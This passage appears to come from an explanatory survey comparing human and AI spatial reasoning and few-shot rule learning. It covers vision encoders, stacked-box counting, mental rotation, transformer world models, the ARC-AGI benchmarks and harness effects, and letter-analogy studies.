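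Psychologists disagreed about whether people use anything like a picture when they reason about space. Zenon Pylyshyn, who later co-wrote the systematicity argument, held that the mind works with symbolic descriptions and that the experience of an image doesn't explain the reasoning.

People also need to find their way around places too large to see at once. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Edward Tolman argued that rats learn the layout of a maze and not just a sequence of turns. In one experiment, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked the route and offered 18 straight paths that fanned out. The most popular path, chosen by 36% of the rats, ended a few inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. A rat that had only memorised turns would have no reason to prefer that path. However, there was a lamp near the food, so the rats could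 have been heading towards the light. Later versions of the experiment had mixed results.

People's mental maps can be useful even though they contain systematic errors. Stevens and Coupe (1978) found that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, when it is to the west. They seem to infer this from the positions of the two states.

### From a picture to a list of vectors

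A vision-language model usually starts by cutting the picture into small squares called patches. In the standard design, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2020), an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch is a list $x_i$ of 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network multiplies this list by a matrix $E$ of learned weights and adds a vector $p_i$ that depends on where the patch was in the picture:

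$$z_i = E x_i + p_i$$

Attention layers then mix information between the patches. This part of the model is called the vision encoder. Another small network converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside the words of the question.

Spatial information can be lost at several points, starting with the camera. An object's width in a photograph is proportional to its real width divided by its distance, so a one-metre-wide box at five metres looks as wide as a two-metre-wide box at ten metres. People and models looking at the same photograph both have to infer depth from other cues.

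Fine detail may also disappear when software shrinks the picture or merges patches. Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open-weight models, merges groups of four patches, so each vector that reaches its language model covers 28 by 28 pixels. If the boundary between two boxes is faint and lies inside that square, the vector may not preserve it. Training an encoder to match pictures with captions may also do little to make it preserve the exact arrangement of objects, since the caption "boxes in a warehouse" fits a picture of six boxes as well as one of seven.

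The language model may also fail to use information that reaches it. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, cite evidence that vision encoders hold enough information to solve some simple tasks that the complete model gets wrong. So we can't tell from a failure on a picture which part of the model caused it.

### Counting stacked boxes

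Splitting a task into smaller questions can help narrow down the cause. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) does this with a task from a children's intelligence test, in which the child counts the objects in a stack, including hidden ones.

When eight cubes are stacked two wide, two deep and two high, a person looking down from above one corner can see seven of them. The eighth, at the bottom of the far corner, must be there because the cube above it would otherwise fall. The researchers generated pictures of stacks like this, made of cubes, boxes or cans, on a grid of up to four by four by four. They removed any hidden object that wasn't holding up something visible, so that every stack had one correct total.

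They also asked nine smaller questions about each picture. One asked what kind of object it showed, which they scored only when models answered with images. This table gives the results for the other eight, the total and a rotation question, when people and models typed their answers:

| Question | People | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects, including hidden ones | 82.1% | 17.7% | 14.8% | 14.1% | 8.3% |
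| Separate clusters | 71.3% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 41.1% | 42.9% |
| Columns | 63.4% | 26.1% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 9.5% |
| Layers | 96.2% | 77.0% | 70.2% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Visible objects | 76.8% | 19.2% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 8.7% |
| Objects in the top layer | 96.4% | 21.1% | 44.9% | 26.5% | 36.6% |
| Objects directly under the top ones | 80.0% | 50.9% | 47.7% | 28.8% | 33.2% |
| All visible objects under the top ones | 83.5% | 42.1% | 37.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% |
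| Visible objects resting on a hidden one | 79.9% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 51.4% | 47.4% |
| Objects that come into view after a 90° turn | 46.4% | 15.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% | 35.1% |

Four other models scored lower than Gemini on the total, so 17.7% was the best result without special training.

The people were members of NVIDIA's in-house annotation team. After three practice questions with feedback, they answered 100 questions of one kind in a row, so their scores are those of fairly well-prepared adults. The models were prompted to output only the answer, so a model without a separate reasoning phase could not work through the columns in text.

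The models scored low mostly because they couldn't count visible objects, rather than because they couldn't infer hidden ones. When a stack had no hidden objects, the eight models together got only 17.6% of the totals right, compared with 91.2% for people. Larger stacks were much harder. Between the smallest and largest stacks, people's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 69.1% and the models' from 31.5% to 1.0%.

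Identical objects are hard to tell apart, so the researchers gave each object a different colour in some pictures. This raised Qwen's accuracy from 16.5% to 24.3% on the same stacks, with similar gains for Gemini and Claude. When Qwen had correctly counted the clusters, columns, layers and visible objects in a picture, it got the total right 78.9% of the time. There were only 123 such pictures, and they were probably the easier ones, but the result again suggests that seeing the objects is the larger problem.

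Rim and colleagues also emphasise that models often give the right total while getting the smaller questions wrong. People do this too. They were better at the total than at counting the visible objects or the columns, and they still got the total right about 59% of the time on pictures where they had miscounted the visible objects. Some of this must be carelessness, or confusion over what counts as a column, because each question came in a separate session. The difference between people and models is clearer when the counts of visible objects and columns were both right. People then gave the right total 90.6% of the time and Qwen 88.9%, but Gemini only 48.0%. Gemini either reached its totals some other way or counted the same picture differently each time.

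### A close result on rotation

On the rotation question, people scored 46.4% and the best model scored 40.1%. The human advantage therefore seems to nearly disappear on mental rotation, the skill that Shepard and Metzler studied.

People's accuracy depends on how they have to answer. The question shows two views of a stack and asks how many objects are visible in the second but not the first. People usually get the number wrong, and to get it right they have to match every object in the two views without a mistake. In another version, the answers were five pictures with different objects coloured in. People scored 96.5% on this version, so they can evidently recognise the right answer even though they usually can't produce the right number. The best model, Claude, scored 41.7%, where guessing would give 20%. The models' instructions in this version mistakenly said that the coloured pictures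 showed the second view, which may have lowered their scores.

Multiple choice didn't help the models with the total. With five numbers to choose from, people got 86.2% right, while every model scored within one percentage point of the 20% expected from guessing.

### Supplying the counts, and practice

When the researchers gave three models the correct answers to the smaller questions, their scores on the total rose from 14–18% to 77–81%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the models mainly had to add the number of visible objects to the number of hidden ones to get the total.

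One possible reason they didn't reach 100% is that the last of the smaller questions counts visible objects resting on a hidden one. This count is too small when two hidden objects are stacked on each other, which happened in 17.9% of the pictures. A model that received this count and added correctly would get about 82% of the totals right, close to the actual scores.

Training had a large effect. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, scored 2.9% on the total before training. The researchers trained it to write out the smaller counts in order and add them up, then rewarded it for correct totals, which raised its score to 62.6%. Although it trained only on cubes, it scored between 56% and 60% on the boxes and cans, compared with 66% on cubes. A smaller version with 7 billion weights improved from 4% to 38% on photographs of 50 real stacks of cardboard boxes.

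Another copy of the 32B model was trained only on totals and reached 40.1%. When it was then asked one of the smaller questions, such as how many layers a stack had, it usually answered with the total, because it had learned to produce one number for this kind of picture.

These gains show that the design of such models doesn't prevent them from counting stacks much better than they do by default. But the gains aren't evidence that the models now learn as people do, because the training pool contained about 136,000 pictures made by the same software as the test, while the people had three practice questions for each block of 100.

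### Looking at one thing at a time

Budny and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for the human advantage. When a picture is complicated, people look at its parts one at a time, which takes longer. A vision-language model processes the whole picture at once and then reasons in text, so it can consider the parts one at a time only if it can name them.

They tested this with three tasks, using people recruited online and models from 2024 and 2025. In one, five of six figures followed the same geometric rule, such as having two parallel lines, and the task was to find the exception. In another, people and models counted up to eight irregular shapes, which were separate or overlapping, and all one colour or all different colours. The third was a flat version of mental rotation, with pairs of letters that were either the same or mirror images. These are the results for the last two:

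| Task | People | Models answering directly | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count separate shapes, one colour | 98.7% | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| Count separate shapes, different colours | 98.5% | 91.3% | 99.7% |
| Count overlapping shapes, one colour | 69.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Count overlapping shapes, different colours | 71.8% | 61.7% | 72.1% |
| Compare rotated letters (guessing gives 50%) | 79.6% | 56.7% | 58.1% |

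The counting results fit the explanation well. A model can keep count by writing "the red one, the blue one, the green one", but it has no simple way to refer to one of several overlapping grey shapes. The reasoning models did as well as people when the shapes had different colours, even if they overlapped, while people gained almost nothing from the colours. The paper reports that reasoning didn't significantly improve performance on overlapping shapes, but its averages rise from 61.7% to 72.1% when the shapes differ in colour, which would support the hypothesis better.

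Across all three tasks, the models were least accurate where people took longest. In the geometry task, for example, people's times and the models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.73. But some problems are harder for everyone, which weakens this as evidence that people and models reason differently. In the same task, people's accuracy and the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.75. People also didn't fully make up for difficulty by taking more time, as their accuracy fell by nearly 30 points when shapes overlapped.

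A better test is to let a model look at parts of the picture in turn. On a set of the harder problems, o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could crop and rotate the images. It scored 88.8% on letters turned by 90° or more, compared with 75.2% for people. But when it had to count eight overlapping shapes of the same colour, it scored 10%, compared with 73.5% for people. Cropping can't isolate a shape that lies partly under another one. The rotation result also doesn't carry over to solid objects. Software can turn a flat letter by moving pixels, but turning a chair would reveal parts that aren't in the photograph.

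If this account is right, people do well on these pictures partly because they work through them in sequence, moving their attention from one shape to the next. That conflicts with the idea that people think spatially while machines think linearly. Shepard and Metzler's participants also seem to have worked gradually, taking longer for larger angles. The models work in sequence too, as Budny and colleagues acknowledge, but only in words. On this view, much of what the models lack is a way to go back to the picture and take the next step there.

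### A model with a rotation tool

Models may be unable to work out how an object would look when rotated, so *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) tested whether a program could rotate it for them. The test used 40 puzzles, each showing an object built from a few cubes and three alternatives. The task is to find the alternative that can't be the original object seen from another angle. People got about 79% of such puzzles right in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 got 50% without help, and guessing would give 33%.

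The researchers gave the model access to software that stored each object in three dimensions. The model could send a command such as "left:30" and receive a picture of the rotated object. The researchers required at least five rounds of commands because the model otherwise tended to answer straight away.

With the tool, GPT-5.2 scored between 50% and 62.5% over ten runs. In its best run, it solved only five more puzzles than it had without the tool. The newer GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, scoring between 45% and 52%.

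The model used the tool mostly to inspect the objects. It looked at a few views, described the object in words, such as a flat plate of four cubes with a fifth attached to a corner, and compared this with descriptions of the alternatives. The researchers never saw it turn one object until it matched another and then confirm the match. When they suggested asking for views all the way around an object, so that the model only had to look for a matching picture, it scored 52.5% and often went back to verbal descriptions.

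The model did much better when the researchers added a command that reset every object to the same standard position, so that matching objects would look identical. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%, depending on the prompt. The model could compare two flat pictures well once they were aligned, so its difficulty was in aligning them.

To do that, the model would have to tell which way an object had turned. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 pictures of an object before and after a 15° turn, for each of six directions, and it named the right direction once. When the object had tipped downwards, the model answered "up" and explained that the top was visible. In a larger test, it had up to 12 rounds to turn an object into a given position and succeeded in 14 of 80 cases.

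Hayashi and Hirata conclude that current models lack a basic sense of depth and movement. However, they also tested VGGT, a specialised network trained to work out camera positions from photographs, and it found the correct rotation in 41 of the same 80 cases. VGGT is a transformer that also cuts images into patches, so that step can't fully explain the other models' failures. They think training explains the difference, since general-purpose models rarely get examples labelled with exact camera angles.

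They also say that even a child can solve these puzzles without much difficulty. That may be true of many of the puzzles, but the adults in the earlier study got about one in five wrong.

### Fitting blocks together

The strongest models in these studies were from early 2026 or before. *PolyComp* (Patel, 2026), a test from August 2026, gives some idea of how newer models do. Each problem shows two views of a solid made of small cubes, along with four pairs of pieces. Only one pair fits together to make the solid. The wrong pairs have the right number of cubes, but one cube is in the wrong place or one piece is a mirror image of the correct one.

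| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The models could reason at length before answering, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged almost 43,000 tokens per answer. A simple program could solve every problem if it were given the positions of the cubes. Each piece fits the grid in at most 24 orientations, so two pieces have at most 576 combinations of orientations to try, along with the places to put them. The difficult part is probably working out the positions from the picture, though Patel didn't test this separately.

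GPT-5.6 Sol got 81% right in one group of problems where the solid was a block split in two, but 34% where it was based on a rectangular loop. Patel suggests that with a block, a wrong piece may be missing a corner or stick out too far, so a model can sometimes eliminate an option without working out how the pieces fit together. If so, the higher scores partly reflect an easier method.

These percentages don't measure the models' general spatial reasoning ability. Of the 120 problems, 100 were chosen because an earlier model, GPT-5.5, got them wrong, and the other 20 because they took it the longest. There is also no human baseline, and Patel describes some of the problems as quite challenging. The results do show that leading models could still fail at these tasks in July 2026, even after extensive written reasoning.

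Nobody seems to have published scores on Spatial-IQ, the rotation puzzles or PolyComp for models released since September 2026, so the gaps may have narrowed.

### Maps inside language models

A language model can learn something about space without ever receiving a picture. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", with no board and no rules. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to guess the contents of each square from the transformer's internal signals. The probe was wrong on less than 2% of squares, compared with about 26% when the transformer had random weights.

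A probe could find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal signals to represent a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when that position could never occur in a real game. This is strong evidence that the model kept track of the board and used it to choose its moves.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and fitted a linear formula to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal signals. For the largest model, the formula explained about 90% of the variation in the positions of places around the world that weren't used to fit it, but it did much worse within New York City. The models evidently contained a rough map of the world, but the study doesn't show that they could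 use it to plan a journey.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested that kind of use in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on taxi trips in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models learned to give directions that almost always followed real streets to the destination, which might suggest that they had learned the street map.

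The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. For a model trained on the shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of successful trips from almost 100% to about two thirds. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the model's directions, it included streets that don't exist and that passed over other streets at impossible angles.

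They also proposed two ways to check whether a model has a map without adding detours. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations for both. If they end at different corners, it should accept some continuations for one that it rejects for the other. A model can often fail these checks and still make a legal next turn almost every time, because many corners allow the same few turns.

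The training data helps explain why the model failed under detours. It was trained on shortest routes, which never include a wrong turn, so it had no examples of how to recover from one. Models trained on random wandering through the city had seen many more combinations of location and destination, and they formed more accurate maps. Vafa and colleagues also found that an Othello model trained on randomly generated games did well on their checks, while one trained on championship games did not. Kenneth Li's clearest results also came from random games. So the two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, and they agree with the experiments in the last section in which more varied data led networks to learn more general rules.

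Nobody gave the taxi task to people, and a person who had memorised a few routes through a strange city might also get lost after one closed road. But the models had practised on millions of trips. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Santhosh Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested models on abilities closer to those of Tolman's rats. The models were given pictures or text describing a walk through an unfamiliar environment, and then had to judge directions and distances, sketch a map or find a shortcut. Leading models of 2024 performed close to chance on several of these tasks.

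## Learning a new rule from a few examples

Most of the tests so far gave models either the rules of a puzzle or thousands of examples to practise on. People often need only a few examples. Someone who watches two rounds of an unfamiliar card game can often guess a rule and join the third. Researchers test this ability with puzzles that give a few examples of a rule without stating it.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

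In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a program's skill by adding training data or building in the solution. Suppose a person and a program play chess equally well, but the person has played 500 games and the program 5 million. By Chollet's measure, the person is more intelligent if both started with equally useful knowledge.

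He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task contributes roughly

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the part of the solution the system had before it began, and experience is the useful information it got from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that a learner couldn't get just by finding the simplest rule that fits its practice examples. Chollet defined all three using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so he published a set of puzzles as a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1.

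The puzzles assume only "core knowledge", which *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes as a grasp of objects, basic topology (such as inside and outside) and simple arithmetic, which children typically acquire before the age of four. The puzzles need no language or facts about the world. Most people are therefore similarly prepared for them, but a language model starts with a very different kind of knowledge, and nobody knows how to adjust its score for that difference.

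### Two rules that fit the same examples

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver gets a new input grid and must produce the entire output grid correctly within two attempts. People see the colours, but researchers usually give language models a digit for each cell, such as 1 for blue and 2 for red.

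Here is an invented puzzle in the same style:

| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A green block of four cells and one red cell | The green block alone |
| Example 2 | A yellow bar of five cells and a blue pair | The yellow bar alone |
| Test | A red block of six cells and one green cell | ? |

One rule that fits both examples is to keep the larger object. Another is to keep the object with the higher digit, since green (3) is kept over red (2) and yellow (4) over blue (1). On the test grid, the first rule leaves the red block, while the second leaves the single green cell.

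Both rules fit the examples, so the solver has to choose between them using its own assumptions. Someone looking at colours would be unlikely to think of the digits. If the test grid had contained a large green block and a small red cell, both rules would have given the same answer, so a correct answer wouldn't have shown which rule the solver used.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The program that won the first public competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations on grids. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. This kind of search soon takes a lot of computation. A library of 50 operations allows 6.25 million sequences of four operations and over 15 billion sequences of six.

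Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle. The best entries of 2024 reached 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in the new puzzle. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on another hidden set. *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives estimated costs of $200 per puzzle at low effort and $20,000 at high effort.

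Two people had scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles. In a larger study, people averaged 64% on a public set, which Beger and colleagues describe as somewhat easier than the private one. So o3-preview probably did better than an average person but not better than a very good solver.

On 24 March 2025, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids but required longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% with added software that repeatedly checked and revised its answers. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1,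 which leaves little room to measure further progress.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the goal or what the keys do, so the player has to work out both by trying things. The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Later levels of a game combine ideas from its earlier levels.

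The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the model takes $a_l$, the model scores

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

with a cap for levels it finishes much faster than the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A model that finishes only the first three levels, using twice the baseline number of actions, gets $(1+2+3) \times 0.25 / 15 = 10\%$. Finishing only the easy first level of every such game at the baseline pace would give 6.7%.

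These are successive best scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, with its own standard software:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure is the one ARC Prize published in April, after it changed the scoring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at release and 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was in the lead. The original baseline was the second-best of ten human players, while the April paper used the upper median of those who finished the level. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the first models therefore mean little, but the rise since then is far too large to be explained by the scoring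 change.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. *VISTA* (2026) reports that 486 members of the public took part, and ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The baseline also leaves out anyone who gave up on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, and it gives this estimate alongside results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Still, a model that scores 62.7% may already outscore an average person.

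### The same model with a better memory

A harness is the software around a model in a test, which sets its prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts. ARC Prize now uses two. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for one model with different amounts of reasoning:

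| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost equally well with the adapter however much it reasoned, but its score with the Standard harness varied from 17.5% to 62.7%. Its main difficulty there was therefore probably keeping track of what it had learned, not working out how the games worked.

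OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. ARC's software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable but software built for the benchmark is not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

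A person playing under the Standard harness would forget their thoughts after every move and have to rely on a notebook. The human testers could remember theirs, so the adapter seems closer to the conditions they played under. The Standard harness is more suitable for comparing different companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that 62.7% is the Astra score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and that some coverage mixed the two harnesses by using Astra's 99.9% instead.

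Astra can learn nearly all of these games efficiently with its provider's memory, but not with only its own notes. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the gap can't be due to what Astra learned in training. A claim about what "the model" can do is therefore incomplete without specifying which memory setup it used.

The choice of harness may even change which model scores highest. ARC Prize's results for November 2026 list GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, apparently with adapters, since the entry for GPT-6 matches its adapter score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) instead puts Fable 5.2 ahead, with a Standard score of 81.2% against 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Standard scores are less certain than ARC Prize's own figures because they come from a news report on a minor site.

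With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels. This is efficient by the benchmark's standard, which differs from Chollet's 2019 definition of efficiency. The score doesn't count what the model learned in training or the computing it does between moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

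### Flexible reasoning, search or practice?

High scores could come from working out new rules flexibly, trying many candidate rules, or practising on similar puzzles. ARC Prize's analysis suggests that flexible reasoning is at least part of the explanation. In each game, Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. Blind trial and error in the games can't explain its scores, because the designers rejected levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 attempts, and extra actions lower the score.

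A model can also search in its reasoning, without taking any actions. Grid puzzles suit this well because the solver can check each candidate rule against the examples. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version designed to reason at length, used 138,000. People also search when they reason, by guessing a rule, testing it and trying another. In either case, the search succeeds only if it produces a suitable candidate before time runs out.

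There is some direct evidence that models have practised on ARC puzzles. During a test, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits 3 and 6 as green and magenta, the colours ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Chollet and colleagues infer that ARC data was well represented in its training, perhaps by accident. A developer could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. After millions of these, a hidden test puzzle might closely resemble one the model had practised. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much such practice raised the scores.

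Very small networks help show what practice can achieve. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data. The company reports that the model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. So a good score on the first test doesn't require broad ability, and most of the skill didn't carry over to harder puzzles of the same kind. CompressARC, a network with just 76,000 weights, solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training only on the puzzle it was solving, so some of the puzzles evidently need neither practice nor much knowledge.

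Skill with the grids doesn't guarantee skill with the games either. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the drop may be due to memory, as it was for Astra, but a model with a general ability to learn new rules would presumably have scored higher.

The best evidence about practice on interactive games comes from a private benchmark called Witness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. The benchmark's creator says this pattern fits training on similar games, though it can't show what Anthropic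 trained on. The evidence also covers only one model, which is older than Astra.

Chollet and colleagues conclude that AI reasoning still depends on knowledge of the subject, whereas human reasoning does not. The claim about AI is plausible given this evidence, but the claim about humans is too strong, because people also reason better about familiar subjects, as in the Wason card task.

### Right answers from unintended rules

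Beger and colleagues asked each model to draw the output grid and state its rule, so they could tell how it had reached a right answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. At least two researchers agreed on whether each rule was wrong, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or captured the intended idea.

In one puzzle, the task is to extract a shape from a patterned background. One person's written rule was, in effect, to take the shape that lies on top of the pattern. When o3 was given the puzzle as digits, it wrote a rule to find the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column. o3's rule works on all three examples, but it would fail if the shape reached the top row.

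The table shows how often each model drew the right grid and how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. The models could run Python code.

| Model (2025) | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Image: right grid | Image: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.1% | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 44.2% | 5.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.9% | 6.9% | 13.8% |

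When o3 was given the puzzles as text, its accuracy overstated how often it found the intended idea, because an unintended rule can still produce the right grid for a particular test. For about 28% of its right grids, the rule it gave was unintended or wrong. Some of these rules compared the digits that stood for colours, much as in the invented puzzle above. Gemini's accuracy also overstated how often it found the intended idea, but Claude's did not.

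With images, all three models worked out the intended rule more often than their accuracy suggests. They often stated the rule correctly and then drew the wrong grid, and they had particular trouble telling how many rows and columns a picture contained. Using code helped with this, and without it o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right at the same level of effort.

People saw the puzzles as images and got 73% of the grids right, about the same as o3 did with text and far more than any model did with images. Only 8% of people's right answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, but the researchers couldn't classify the rules for about another fifth. If all of those rules were unintended, the share would be 27%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the difference between people and o3 is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

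For both people and models, a stated rule may also differ from the method that produced the answer. No one seems to have published the same analysis for the models that now score over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so we don't know how often their right answers come from the intended rules.

### Letter strings in altered alphabets

A similar dispute concerns letter puzzles. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? The usual answer is "i j k m", which replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and to university students. GPT-3 generally did as well as the students or better, without any training on the task.

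The ordinary alphabet is very common in training data, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) wrote matched variants that used altered alphabets, and they printed the altered alphabet in each problem. For example, if d and k swap places, the alphabet begins a b c k e f g h i j d l. If "e f g" changes to "e f h", then "h i j" should change to "h i d", because d now follows j. A solver who answers "h i k" has used the ordinary alphabet.

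People remained accurate on these variants, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate. The models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet when asked directly, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered alphabets mainly test whether a model can count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it did about as well as people on these problems.

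This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule when software counted the letters' positions. It doesn't fully answer the criticism, because people didn't need code, and counting should matter little when the rule only requires the next letter. The two sides also seem to be asking different questions, with Webb and colleagues asking whether a model can see the analogy at all, and Lewis and Mitchell asking whether it can use that ability on unfamiliar material.

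In a later study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell found that the gap between people and models was clearest on simple problems. On more complex ones, both did poorly, even with the ordinary alphabet. In *Can Large Language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson and colleagues gave similar puzzles to children, adults and language models. The children and adults could easily transfer the rule from familiar letters to Greek letters and arbitrary symbols, but the models could not.

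All of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a full comparison for the leading models of 2026. Newer models can write out an altered alphabet position by position, or run code to look up the next letter. They would probably solve most of the simple variants, but that is a guess based on their results with ciphers and grids.

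## Measuring brittleness

If a model solves letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet but fails in an altered one, it may be brittle. But the altered puzzles might be harder, or the failures might be due to chance. To separate these explanations, researchers need a well-chosen second test and a measure that accounts for difficulty and chance.

### New test sets made by the old recipe

One way to measure brittleness is to test a model on new data that differs as little as possible from the original test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original creators' steps. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time as the originals, and paid workers on the same platform to check them using the original instructions.

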